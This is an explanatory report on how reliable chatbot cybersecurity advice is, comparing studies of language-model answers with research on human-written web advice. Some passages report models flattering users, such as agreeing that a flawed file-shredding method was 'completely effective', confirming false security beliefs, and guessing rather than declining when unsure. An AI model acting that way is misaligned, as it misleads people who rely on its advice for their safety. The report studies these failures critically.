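# How reliable language-model cybersecurity advice is for practitioners and ordinary users

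## What counts as reliable security advice

Cybersecurity advice is guidance on protecting accounts, devices, networks and data from people who want to misuse them. Many people now ask for it from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These chatbots use large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from large amounts of text and write answers word by word. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified 14,727 questions and requests about security or privacy in a public collection of real chatbot conversations. People who ask for this advice are either ordinary users, who have no security training and want to protect their own accounts and devices, or practitioners, such as system administrators and security analysts, who secure systems as part of their job.

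Suppose an ordinary user types, "Someone changed the password on my Google account and I can't get in. What do I do?" A useful answer sends them to Google's account recovery page and passes on Google's advice to use a device, browser and place where they normally sign in, and to try not to skip questions, because a wrong guess does not end the attempt. It should also mention that, according to Google's *Set up recovery options*, Google may keep sending codes to the old phone number or email address for seven days after the recovery details change. If the intruder changed the phone number yesterday, the old phone may still open the account, but in two weeks it probably won't.

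Naming a trusted friend as a "recovery contact" is a sensible precaution for a Google account, but a chatbot might suggest it too late, to someone who is already locked out. Under the rules in Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts*, users cannot add a contact while locked out, and a contact cannot help until seven days after accepting.

An administrator who has patched a SharePoint server (Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation) against a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting may ask whether the patch is enough. It isn't, because attackers may already have stolen the server's machine keys, the secret values it uses to check that data coming back from a browser is genuine. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), warned that attackers were using three SharePoint flaws to break in and steal these keys. Anyone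 who holds them can forge requests that the server trusts, and so get back into a fully patched machine, as the trade site ComplexDiscovery explains. The administrator therefore needs to confirm that the update worked, search for anything the intruder left behind, and only then replace the keys, because a key-stealing program still on the server could take the new ones too.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

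During training, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. It ends up with patterns for computing how probable each possible next word is, rather than a list of facts with dates and sources. The software picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

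Many chatbots can also use retrieval, which means fetching documents from the web or a company's own files and giving them to the model to base its answer on. For the SharePoint question, this could decide whether the answer is any good, because the official guidance has changed. During an earlier wave of attacks, Microsoft told customers in *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) to replace the machine keys and restart the web server after updating. In *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), CISA advised replacing the keys, patching, replacing the keys again and restarting. CISA already urged administrators in 2025 to inspect their systems by hand, but its 2026 alert explicitly tells them to look for key-stealing programs before replacing the keys. A model that does not search and whose training text ends in 2025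 can at best reproduce the older order.

Outdated training data affects ordinary users too. Google introduced recovery contacts in October 2025 (Android Authority, 2025), so a model trained on earlier text won't have learned about them. Models can also repeat old instructions, which stay in the training text after a product changes. In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) had security researchers grade answers from GPT, Gemini and Llama models that newer ones have since replaced. Gemini's steps for securing Safari began in a "Preferences" menu that Safari no longer had.

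Directions to an outdated menu were once correct, but a hallucination, which is a fluent statement by a model that is false or made up, may never have been true. In the same study, Gemini's output included the claim that AVG Mobile Security for iOS, a real security app, did not exist. A reader can't tell an outdated menu from an invented one, because the button is missing in both cases.

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns from text in which some facts follow no pattern and appear only once, such as a birthday mentioned in a single obituary. They prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Many security facts are similar, such as the menu path on a little-used router.

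The second stage of training should teach the model to hold back when it is unsure, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state a penalty for wrong answers in advance. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 90% sure.

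*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations for hallucination. The first is that human raters, whose judgements steer later training, prefer answers that agree with them. The second is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues object that one could easily build a system that never hallucinates, by having it answer a fixed list of questions from a database and output "I don't know" to everything else. That system would refuse nearly everyone, including the person locked out of Google. The proof therefore has little bearing on practice, where the useful aim is a chatbot that declines when it should.

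Retrieval reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. A model that has learned to guess may still do so when a search finds nothing conclusive, and the pages it finds may be out of date or contain false information that an attacker planted.

### The qualities that studies measure

Accuracy is the share of an answer's statements that are correct. In the 2024 study, Gemini claimed that a good VPN (an encrypted tunnel for internet traffic) protects against phishing, which is inaccurate because a VPN will carry a password to a fake login page just as it would to a real one. Completeness, which Prakash and colleagues call thoroughness, is how much of the necessary information the answer contains. When they asked what to do after someone compromises the master password of a password manager, the models did not mention changing all the passwords stored in it. Relevance is the share of the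 answer that bears on the question. When asked how to install an internet-connected camera securely, GPT gave instructions for mounting it.

Two further qualities, actionability and priority, concern whether a person can use the advice. An answer is actionable if the asker can carry it out now, with effort and expense that fit the problem. In *HelpBench*, a test built from 450 questions posted on Reddit, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) found that one model recommended getting rid of a device because of a suspected infection. Another answer, to someone who wanted tighter privacy settings on payment apps, proposed opening an account at a different bank. Both measures might work, but few people should start with them. Priority means putting first whatever has to happen first. All three models in the 2024 study advised backing up a computer before removing malware, which risks copying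 the infected files into the backup.

Judging the last two qualities requires more than one answer. Consistency is how much repeated answers to the same question agree, whether or not they are right. Kim and colleagues put each of 270 questions to a model ten times and compared all 45 pairs of answers to each question. They first extracted the sentences that addressed the substance of the question, then used a separate model to check whether the sentences from each answer in a pair implied those from the other.

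Inconsistencies between answers vary a good deal in seriousness. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 answered someone who thought that a site with HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, must be safe. One answer said that HTTPS provides encryption and a check on the domain name, while the other mentioned only encryption. Kim and colleagues class this as a contradiction, and the first answer is better, but both corrected the more important mistake, the belief that HTTPS makes a site safe. A difference between two runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro looks smaller but could do more harm. Both gave the usual default permissions for Linux files, which let every user on the machine read them, but only one added the stricter setting for private data.

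Consistent answers are not necessarily good. Of the five models Kim and colleagues tested, the most consistent one gave the worst answers.

An answer is well calibrated when the confidence it states or implies matches how often such answers are right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, if a chatbot judges suspicious emails, nearly all the messages it labels "almost certainly a scam" should be scams, and a smaller share of those it labels "possibly a scam". A chatbot that labels every message "almost certainly a scam" may be right quite often, but its labels don't help users tell scams from legitimate messages.

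### Accurate answers that leave people exposed

One question in HelpBench came from a person who routinely destroyed sensitive files by moving them into a vault made with Cryptomator, a program that keeps files encrypted, then locking the vault, deleting its password and running a shredding tool over it. They asked whether all this was necessary or whether deleting a file inside the vault was enough. One model's answer correctly explained that deletion inside the vault is already quite secure, and it called the full method thorough. But it didn't mention that moving a file into the vault creates an encrypted copy and deletes the original in the ordinary way, so recovery tools may be able to restore the unencrypted original even after the vault is shredded.

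Meiklejohn and colleagues score such answers with a rubric for each question, a weighted list of things an answer should contain or avoid. The score is the share of available points the answer earns. This one earned 24 out of 43, or 55.8%. Thirteen of the 24 came from avoiding faults such as slang and needless length. Three more came from putting the most important information first, though that information was the mistaken verdict that the method was thorough. So an answer that might leave every file recoverable got a middling score, and an average over many questions would hide the error.

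"Install the patch" can also be correct but incomplete advice. During the 2025 attacks on Microsoft SharePoint servers, Nick Hyatt, an analyst at the security firm GuidePoint, explained in CRN's *‘Patching Is Not Enough’ With Microsoft SharePoint Server Attacks* that if an administrator patches a server without replacing its keys, the attacker still has access. An administrator who only installs the patch may stop looking for the intruder.

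### Why security is a hard field to advise in

Security advice can go out of date because attackers adapt to it. People once learned to look for the padlock that browsers show beside an HTTPS address, so criminals obtained certificates for their fake sites. By 2019, more than half of phishing addresses used HTTPS, according to figures that Prakash and colleagues cite. Llama's answer in their study still described the padlock as a sign that a site is "secure and legitimate". The two Claude answers from 2026 both warned against that belief, so the models have caught up on this point, but their advice will lag again when attackers change tactics.

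Security advice can go out of date when products change, and tests tend to avoid this problem. Meiklejohn and colleagues dropped every HelpBench question whose answer depended on a particular version of an app or operating system, because menus change so quickly. This keeps their rubrics valid for longer, but it also means that a good score is weak evidence that a chatbot can find the right button today.

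The right answer also depends on who the threat is. The advice for malware from a stranger is to remove it promptly. If an abusive partner installed spyware on the phone, sudden removal can alert the abuser and provoke violence, yet most of the models that Meiklejohn and colleagues tested gave the technical steps without mentioning this risk. When asked how to hide a location from an abuser, one model suggested visiting a shop in disguise because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". To answer well, the chatbot would often have to ask who might be watching, because the person may not think to mention it.

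Users also get little feedback on security advice, because bad advice usually has no visible effect until an attack comes, and sometimes none even then. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, tells people to suspect a takeover when they can't log in or when they get notice of a password change they didn't make, but some intrusions produce neither sign. Northern Ireland's Cyber Security Centre warns in *Recovering Hacked Accounts* that criminals can set up a mail rule that sends them a copy of every message, which lets them reset the victim's passwords on other accounts. Military Consumer, a US government site, also tells people to look for such rules after a break-in. Someone who follows a chatbot's answer that omits this check will change the password, see a normal inbox and conclude that the chatbot solved the problem, and may well rate the answer highly if asked.

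Kim and colleagues note that a chatbot answers in a private conversation, where no other readers review the answer. On a public forum, another reader might have pointed out the missing step.

### Explaining, recommending and acting

People use chatbots for security in different ways, and the consequences of a mistake differ too. Some want an explanation, like the person in HelpBench who asked whether someone with physical access to a pair of AirPods could use them to track a phone's location. Others want a recommendation, like the person who had filed a privacy complaint about a YouTube video, saw the uploader restrict it to paying members, and asked whether to complain again. The two can be hard to separate in practice. "Is Temu the shopping app safe?", a question from Kim and colleagues' collection, asks for an assessment, but the person asking will probably decide whether to install the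 app based on the reply.

The third use is acting, in which a model connected to tools changes a setting or runs a command on the user's behalf. An administrator who reads a recommendation to replace the SharePoint keys immediately can check it against CISA's alert first, but a model with access to the server may replace them before anyone checks, while the key-stealing program is still running. In this report, advice means explaining and recommending. The report also considers acting through tools where a recommendation becomes an action without anyone checking it, as when an administrator pastes a suggested command into a live server without reading it.

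## How good human-written security advice is

People who don't ask a chatbot about security usually ask a friend, follow the news or search the web. Web pages are the most important comparison because chatbots directly replace them and language models are trained on them.

For *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (2020), Redmiles, Warford and colleagues paid 50 crowdworkers to write search queries about security, such as "common malware", and in September 2017 saved the top 20 Google results for each of 110 queries. To find pages that an authority might point people to, they also asked ten people, including security researchers, university IT staff and librarians, which websites they would recommend. Crowdworkers then removed pages that were not mainly about online security, privacy or safety, leaving 1,264 documents.

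Two of the researchers recorded everything that the documents people found when looking for security advice told them to do. About half of the documents were no help, as 229 were advertisements for security products and another 421 gave no advice that anyone could act on. The other 614 contained 2,780 recommendations, 374 of them distinct.

The study's raters were 41 security professionals and 1,586 users who matched the US population in age, gender, race, education and income. To measure comprehensibility, three users took a test on each document, in which some words were missing and they had to pick the right ones from a list of plausible alternatives. A score above 50% counts as partial comprehension and above 60% as full comprehension.

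To measure actionability, three users rated how confident they were that they could follow each recommendation, and how time-consuming, disruptive and difficult it would be. To measure efficacy, three professionals judged whether following it would improve a typical user's security, make no difference or do harm. If they thought it would help, they estimated how much it would reduce the user's risk. They also said whether they would recommend it first, among their top three, five or ten, lower down, or not at all. These ratings are all opinions, since nobody in the study followed the advice or counted break-ins.

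### Sound advice, one piece at a time

At least two of the three professionals judged 333 of the 374 individual recommendations (89%) effective. The full results are in Redmiles's 2019 dissertation, *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*. Most raters found 26 recommendations useless, such as using an unbranded smartphone, and seven harmful, such as basing passwords on upcoming events. Each professional gave a different answer on the remaining eight, which included the familiar advice not to open attachments from unknown senders. Pages seldom repeated the harmful recommendations, which made up only about 0.5% of the 2,780 recommendations counted with repeats.

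Users were somewhat or very confident that they could follow three quarters of the recommendations, and they gave only 49 the worst rating on any of the four scales. But those 49 include using unique passwords and using a password manager. All three professionals who rated each of these called it effective, and they typically estimated that it would halve a user's risk.

### Too many priorities

The professionals were much less helpful about what to do first. By the median of the three ratings, they put 118 recommendations in the "top 5" and 25 more even higher. Users put 146 recommendations among the top three things they should do.

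The study's design explains part of this. Each professional rated an average of 38 recommendations, in random batches of ten, without having to compare them with the whole list. Raters could put more than five recommendations in their top five. But a rater who took the label literally would have used it for only five of the 374, and would usually have seen at most one of those in a random 38. Instead, 38% of the whole list ended up in the top five or higher.

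An earlier survey, *no one can hack my mind* (Ion, Reeder and Consolvo, 2015), compared the security habits of 231 experts and 294 web users. The survey asked each expert for the three best pieces of advice for someone who is not tech-savvy. They gave 152 different pieces of advice, only 45 of which came from four or more experts. The most popular, keeping systems and software up to date, came from 90 of the 231 experts. Some of the advice was contradictory, with a few experts recommending that people write their passwords down and others advising against it.

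Redmiles and colleagues suggest that experts can't narrow the list because it is hard to show that a precaution is useless, an idea they take from the researcher Cormac Herley. Someone who skips a precaution and comes to no harm may just have been lucky. Any measure that would stop some conceivable attack therefore looks worthwhile, and when new attacks bring new advice, the old advice stays. Redmiles adds that experts worry about different things, so someone who deals with hijacked accounts all day will have a different top three from someone who works on privacy.

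The professionals also distinguished poorly between recommendations when they estimated risk. They typically estimated that an effective recommendation would cut a user's risk by 37.5%. If each recommendation cut the remaining risk by that share, following any five would remove about 90% of the risk, and the other 328 would hardly matter. Either many of the recommendations guard against the same attacks, or the estimates are too high.

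Redmiles and colleagues also computed one overall ranking, using a method that fills in missing ratings based on patterns in the existing ones. Three of the top ten entries are versions of the advice to use a different password for each account. Another is "You should remember your passwords", which almost nobody with dozens of different passwords can do.

### What experts do and what other people do

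Experts also behave differently from the people they advise. In Ion and colleagues' 2014 survey, experts stood out most clearly for installing updates, using password managers and turning on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. Busse, Schäfer and Smith repeated the study about four years later in *Replication*, with 288 ordinary users and 75 mostly European experts, and found that little had changed.

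A second repeat found more change. Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Replication*, surveyed 990 ordinary users and 75 experts and interviewed 35 more experts. By then 93% of ordinary users had two-factor authentication on at least one account, against 99% of experts. This is a success for the advice, although many services now require a second factor, so people may not have chosen it. Password managers have spread more slowly, and 44% of ordinary users did not use one, compared with 9% of experts. Most ordinary users (73%) still ran separate antivirus software, but only 33% of experts did. Some experts said the protection built into Windows is now good enough for most people.

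The comparison between the two groups is rough. All the ordinary users lived in the United States and 92% of the experts lived in Europe, so some of the differences may be due to country rather than expertise. The researchers also reached 48 of the 75 experts through personal contacts.

Ortloff and colleagues asked both groups to rate the use of AI such as ChatGPT for security advice. On a five-point scale, 49% of the experts gave it one of the two lowest marks and 25% one of the two highest. Ordinary users were only slightly more positive, with 38% giving it one of the two lowest marks for effectiveness and 27% one of the two highest. The survey didn't show participants any AI answers, so they were rating the idea of using AI rather than the quality of its advice. They also answered in 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones available then.

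### The password rule

Experts can also agree and be wrong. One of the 374 recommendations was not to change passwords unless someone else may have got hold of them. All three professionals who rated it called it harmful, and their median estimate was that it would raise a user's risk by 30%. But as Redmiles and colleagues point out, the US standards body NIST had already given this advice in its 2017 guidelines, two years before the ratings.

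The older rule was to change passwords every few months, in case someone had stolen one unnoticed. But people who have to do this tend to make small, predictable changes, such as adding one to the number at the end, so an attacker with the old password can often guess the new one.

Two of three professionals also called it harmful to store passwords, which Redmiles and colleagues count as another case of experts lagging behind NIST. Yet all three raters of "Use a password manager" called that effective, even though a password manager stores passwords. The two who called storing passwords harmful may have imagined a text file on the desktop. A recommendation of four or five words omits such details, so its rating may depend on what the rater pictured.

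A panel of three is small, and other experts may have known better. Only three of the 231 experts in the 2014 survey volunteered frequent password changes as one of their top pieces of advice. But experts do disagree on some password questions. When Ortloff and colleagues asked experts to rate the advice "Don't write down passwords on paper", 41% thought it good and 32% thought it poor.

This matters for testing chatbots because someone has to decide which answers are right. If a chatbot had advised a user to keep an uncompromised password, this panel would have marked the advice as harmful, even though it follows NIST. A model trained on pages written under the old rule may repeat that rule, and experts who learned it at the same time may approve.

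### Whether people can understand the advice

In *First Steps Toward Measuring the Readability of Security Advice*, Redmiles, Morales and colleagues applied the Flesch Reading Ease formula to 1,878 documents from the same searches and referrals. The formula scores a text from 0 to 100 based on the length of its sentences and words, with higher scores meaning easier reading. The documents averaged 48.7, about as hard as Wikipedia and much harder than well-known books, which averaged 68.1. Only 22% were at the "standard" level, which suits middle-school readers, or easier. Government pages were the hardest, and those found through the searches averaged 34.4.

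A formula like this does not measure whether anyone understood the text, and the 2020 study's missing-word test gave rather different results. The formula rated the US Department of Homeland Security's pages among the hardest, with a score of 31.3, but readers scored above 50% on them, which counts as partial comprehension. Facebook's pages were among the easiest by the formula, at 59.2, but readers averaged only 37.9%. Short words may not help much if they name settings the reader has never seen.

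The documents scored 47.5% on average, according to Redmiles and colleagues' slides on the study, and 55% of them reached partial comprehension. Pages about passwords averaged only 43.6%, though almost a quarter of all the recommendations concerned passwords, so the advice people meet most often is among the hardest to understand. Question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow scored below 40%, but this matters less because they are meant for people with technical knowledge.

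### Whether it makes sense to ignore the advice

Many people read security advice and then don't follow it, and Herley argued in 2009 that this can be rational. Everyone has to spend time on precautions, but successful attacks are rare and the losses from them are limited. If the time all users spend on a precaution is worth more than the losses it prevents, people are better off overall without it.

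The slides from the 2020 study quote estimates that phishing costs American victims between $61 million and $3 billion a year in direct losses. If 200 million people spent one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, that would take about 1.2 billion hours a year. At $10 an hour, the checking would cost about $12 billion, four times the higher estimate, so it would not be worth it even if it stopped every attack.

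Several things weaken this conclusion. Direct losses don't include the days victims spend recovering their accounts, or the harm to friends whom a thief cheats using a hijacked account. Losses might also be higher if nobody took precautions. And people differ widely from the average, so a minute a day may be a waste for most users but well worth it for an activist or someone with an abusive partner. The argument is strongest against precautions that need constant attention, and much weaker against automatic updates, which take a minute to turn on and little effort afterward.

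It also matters whether the advice people ignore is the least important. In the 2020 study, users' priorities agreed only weakly with the professionals', with a correlation of 0.175 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). The advice people followed depended much more on their own ranking than on the experts'. This mismatch would matter more if the experts' ranking were more reliable. Redmiles and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure which precautions prevent break-ins, and that advice-givers should then cut the list to the few that do the most for the least effort.

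### Recipes for administrators

Redmiles and colleagues left out recommendations meant for practitioners, who also search the web when they have something to set up. In *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security*, Simoiu, Nguyen and Durumeric (2021) studied one common task, setting up a web server to encrypt its connections. An administrator has to choose which versions of the encryption protocol, TLS (formerly SSL), and which ciphers, or encryption methods, the server will accept. If the server accepts outdated versions or ciphers, an attacker may be able to read or tamper with the traffic.

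Four researchers separately listed searches that an administrator might make about the two most popular web server programs, Apache and Nginx, such as "secure nginx ssl settings". They went through the first three pages of Google results, did the same for Nginx in German, Russian and French, and found 466 different pages. Most were blogs, about a quarter were commercial sites (including official documentation), and 12% were posts on forums such as Stack Overflow. About 40% of the pages had no settings that an administrator could copy.

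Recipes rarely cover every setting, and a server keeps its defaults for the rest. So the researchers applied each recipe to the default settings of Apache and Nginx on several versions of Ubuntu, a common server operating system, and graded the result. An A means the best available settings, a B means safe but not the best, a C means weak and an F means badly broken.

Only 7.3% of the recipes earned an A, while 88% got a B or a C and 4% got an F. A B is safe, but 28% of the recipes allowed insecure ciphers, and 8% left the server open to known attacks. A recipe can leave a server insecure by omitting something as easily as by giving bad advice. Some recipes list what to turn off, and one that turns on every protocol version except SSLv2 also leaves SSLv3 on if the server software still supports it, although researchers showed in 2014 how to attack SSLv3.

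Administrators may have done somewhat better than these percentages suggest, because good recipes tended to come earlier in the search results. Recipes graded A appeared at about position 10 on average and those graded C at about 13, and two of the pages that came up most often were Mozilla's configuration generator and Nginx's official documentation. But the grades are lenient by current standards. For example, 89% of the recipes allowed TLS 1.0, which the IETF formally retired in 2021, and a recipe could do so and still earn an A.

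It is not clear how much harm the bad recipes did. When Simoiu and colleagues scanned the most popular websites in 2019, at most 4% of the Apache sites and 20% of the Nginx sites had settings that matched any of the recipes. About 90% of all the sites had safe settings, mainly because large hosting companies such as Cloudflare choose the settings for their customers. Among sites with a configuration that no other site used, which suggests that someone had set it up by hand, 57% were insecure. Many of the experts whom Ortloff and colleagues interviewed likewise wanted ordinary users to have products that are secure by default, so that people need less advice.

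### Comparing people's advice with a chatbot's answers

The 89% from the 2020 study and a chatbot's score, such as the 55.8% that the answer about shredding encrypted files earned in HelpBench, measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that people give much better advice. The professionals in the 2020 study judged each recommendation on its own, for a typical user, so a page lost nothing by leaving out something important, whereas an answer in HelpBench loses points for that. They might well have approved of every recommendation in the shredding answer, because its worst fault was an omission.

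Good general advice can also be wrong for the person who asks. Backing up files is a sensible habit, but the models in Prakash and colleagues' study advised it just before removing malware, which is the wrong time. A web page about backups would make the same mistake for a reader whose computer is already infected, and a rater judging "back up your data" as general advice wouldn't notice. Web pages would probably score well below 89% if someone graded them with rubrics, because they can't respond to what the reader has already tried.

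A fair comparison would take a set of real questions, collect answers from both people and models, and have the same raters score them all without knowing which were which. Neither Redmiles and colleagues nor Simoiu and colleagues did this, and the surveys of experts collected advice that didn't answer any particular person's question. The result would also depend heavily on which people gave the answers, because human advice includes blog posts, forum replies and an hour with a patient IT technician, and ordinary users can't always get the last.

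About 3% of the web pages with advice contained something that most of the professionals called harmful. As a rough comparison, a chatbot that gave harmful advice in one answer out of ten would compare poorly with an ordinary search if similar raters judged both. The 3% figure may be unreliable, because the raters counted NIST's advice on passwords as harmful, and at least some of them would presumably have accepted a page that gave the old rule. A chatbot has more room to improve on web pages by choosing what a particular person should do first, which experts could not agree on, and by explaining it in words that person understands, which nearly half of the pages failed to do.

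## Answers to everyday security and privacy questions

Advice pages on the web tell every reader the same things, while chatbots get a wider mix of requests, many from people with a particular problem. Kim and colleagues found their 14,727 security and privacy prompts in WildChat, a public log of 3.2 million chatbot conversations. WildChat's creators collected the conversations through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, so the people in the log probably know more about technology than most chatbot users.

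Two researchers read 450 of the prompts, 50 from each of nine subjects, and sorted them by what the person wanted.

| What the person wanted | Share of the 450 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 33.3% | What phishing is |
| Help with their own situation | 20.9% | An appeal asking Google to unblock an account |
| Code or text on a security topic | 13.8% | Help building an app with security features |
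| Protection | 11.8% | Whether the shopping app Temu is safe |
| Information about the chatbot | 10.2% | Whether its makers trained it on Reddit posts |
| Help with something harmful | 6.9% | Gathering information about someone in secret |
| Unclear | 3.1% | No recognisable request |

Some of these requests have no equivalent on an advice page. For example, 18 of the 53 people who wanted protection asked for a reply that would waste a scammer's time. In the general knowledge group, 43 of the 150 prompts were homework, mostly pasted exam questions.

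The shares are more accurate for the sample than for the log. Only 377 of the 14,727 prompts in the log concerned platform rules and bans, but 50 of the 450 sampled prompts did, and 35 of those 50 came from people with a problem of their own, often a banned account. Weighting each subject by its size in the log lowers the share for help with one's own situation to roughly 13% and raises the share for general knowledge to about 38%. This correction is rough because a prompt can belong to several subjects.

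### Tests of older chatbots

Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, tested whether chatbots would correct people's mistaken beliefs. They collected 122 misconceptions, such as that websites with HTTPS are trustworthy, from academic studies of what the public believes. In March 2023 they asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, whether each claim was true.

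When the researchers asked about each false claim once, Bard agreed with 26.2% of the claims and ChatGPT with 16.4%, an average of 21.3%. ChatGPT rejected about as many claims as Bard (70.5% against 72.1%) but more often avoided taking a position, so its lower rate of agreement doesn't show that it knew more.

Chen and colleagues then asked about each claim four more times, and counted a chatbot as wrong if it agreed even once in the five tries. The error rates rose to 30.3% for Bard and 27.0% for ChatGPT. Some rise was inevitable even though the answers hadn't become worse, because each extra try was another chance to be wrong. Still, for 27% of the claims, if five people had each asked ChatGPT, at least one would have been told the claim was true. When the researchers replaced the four repeats with four paraphrases, the rates rose again to 39.3% for Bard and 33.6% for ChatGPT. The number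 of tries was the same, so the wording of the question must have mattered too.

All 122 claims in the test were false, so a chatbot that answered "no" to everything would have had a perfect score, and the results don't measure how often either chatbot would reject a true claim.

Prakash and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 open questions such as "What makes for a secure password?" They took most of the questions from the FAQ pages of more than 50 organisations, including government agencies, universities and security companies. Five researchers spent six months comparing 900 answers with authoritative sources. They rated 73% of the answers as fully accurate and 26% as partly accurate, which leaves about 1% that were wrong. They rated 68% as thorough.

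Only 415 of the 900 answers had no fault, but this is less bad than it sounds because the researchers also marked answers down for not opening with a reply to the question. About 17% of the answers had this fault. For example, an answer about whether to trust Google Password Manager began by describing what it is.

GPT-4's answers were accurate, thorough and relevant for 44% of questions that named a product, platform or company, compared with 60% of other questions. Its answers were thorough for 57% of how-to questions, compared with 77% of questions about concepts.

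### The mistakes those chatbots made

To see whether other models made the same mistakes, Prakash and colleagues asked Gemini and Llama 3 some of the questions that GPT-4 had failed. Every type of mistake appeared again. The researchers didn't score the two models overall, because a test made up of another model's failures would have been unfair to them.

All three models recommended mixing capitals, numbers and symbols in passwords and changing them regularly, although NIST had already stopped supporting both rules. The researchers found this outdated advice in 65 answers.

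Another 15 answers relied too much on HTTPS, mostly by treating the padlock as proof that a site was legitimate. The models also exaggerated what security products, particularly VPNs, can do. All three models said that a VPN could prevent identity theft. GPT-4 said that if a company suffered a data breach, information that a customer had sent over a VPN would be less useful to the thieves. This is wrong because a VPN encrypts data for only part of the way to the company. The company receives the data in readable form and stores it the same way as other customers' data, so thieves who break in get the stored copy.

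The researchers suspect that the models learned such claims from marketing, because some answers read like product websites. One described the password manager Dashlane as "well-established and reputable". They couldn't check this, since the companies that make the models don't disclose their training data.

Wrong directions were the most common content error in the answers. The researchers counted 169 cases of invented, outdated or missing menu steps across the three models. Sometimes the steps were real but impossible to carry out in the order given. For a malware infection, for example, GPT-4 suggested disconnecting the computer from the internet and then downloading antivirus software.

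These models are old, and none of them routinely cited sources. More recent studies better reflect what people get from a chatbot today.

### HelpBench

Meiklejohn and colleagues built HelpBench from Reddit posts written between 2021 and 2024, with 50 questions on each of nine topics. They had Gemini reword the posts to sound like messages to a chatbot, then corrected the results by hand. Rewording also makes it harder for a model to do well by remembering the original thread. Experts wrote a rubric for every question, usually starting from a Gemini draft, and a second expert checked each rubric.

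The researchers then asked 18 models each question five times, which produced 40,500 answers. That was too many to mark by hand, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores other models' answers.

The average score was 82%. GPT 5.0 scored highest, at 87%, and Qwen 3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored lowest, at 67%. The models did best on scams (88%) and worst on moderation tools (77%), a category that covers blocking people, reporting them and getting content taken down. Newer versions were not reliably better. Between versions of the same model, scores mostly rose or fell by no more than three points, and Grok 4.20 did worse than Grok 4.

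About 14% of the answers, or roughly one in seven, scored below 65%, though the paper describes this as "one in ten". The share ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3.

### What a rubric score means

One question in HelpBench is about Tor, a network that hides which websites a person visits by passing the traffic through volunteers' computers. The addresses of Tor's ordinary entry points are public, so governments can block them. A bridge is an entry point left off the public list. The person asked why a government couldn't request bridges from the Tor Project, since anyone can.

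A censor can obtain Tor bridges and block them, but collecting all of them is slow, and add-ons called pluggable transports disguise the traffic so that it doesn't look like Tor. The rubric has five factual items. An answer earns points for including the statement in a positive item and for leaving out the statement in a negative item.

| Statement | Weight | Full answer | Flawed answer | Empty answer |
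|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete list of bridges is slow or difficult to get | +5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pluggable transports disguise Tor traffic | +5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Governments can obtain and block bridges | +3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Governments can easily block all bridges | −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bridges do not conceal the use of Tor | −5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total out of 21 | | 21 | 13 | 8 |
| Score | | 100% | 62% | 38% |

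The person asked why bridges work even though governments can get them. The flawed answer leaves out the main reason and falsely claims that governments can easily block them all. These are its only two errors, but together they ruin the answer. It still scores 62%, while an empty answer scores 38% because it contains no mistakes.

Meiklejohn and colleagues chose this method so that every score would fall between 0 and 100%. If they subtracted points for false claims instead, the flawed answer would get 5 out of 13, or 38%, and the empty one would get zero. HelpBench scores are therefore higher than they would be if false claims lost points, and 82% shouldn't be read as "82% correct".

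Every rubric also includes items about delivery. In the rubric for the question about shredding encrypted files, these are worth 13 points, 3 for the order of the answer and 10 for avoiding faults of length and style. If the Tor rubric has the same 13 points, a short, polite version of the flawed answer would get at least 23 out of 34 (68%), and up to 76% if the judge also approved of its order, so it would not be among the 14% of answers that scored low.

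Poor delivery can also lower a sound answer's score. Qwen 3's answers contained 83% of the facts that the experts wanted, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's 82%. They contained 12% of the errors on the experts' lists, against Claude's 9%. But they had 86% of the delivery faults, against Claude's 19%, which explains most of the 17-point gap between the two models' overall scores. So some of the 14% are probably correct answers that went on too long, while some seriously misleading answers must have scored above 65%. The 14% figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots give harmful advice, and could be too high or too low.

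### Dangerous omissions

The answer about the encrypted vault that scored 55.8% was quite typical, since the models averaged 53% on that question. The person had described their method as "completely effective", and in the answer the researchers print, the model agreed.

Another person had lost access to an account on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and mentioned spending half an hour making four new ones. Sites commonly treat a burst of new accounts as a warning sign, so this was probably making things worse. Most of the answers didn't point this out.

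Omissions are most dangerous for people whose partner or ex-partner is the threat. One example is the missing warning that removing a partner's spyware can be dangerous. When asked about stalking, some models dismissed possible location tracking as mere intimidation, which might persuade someone to stop looking for a real tracker.

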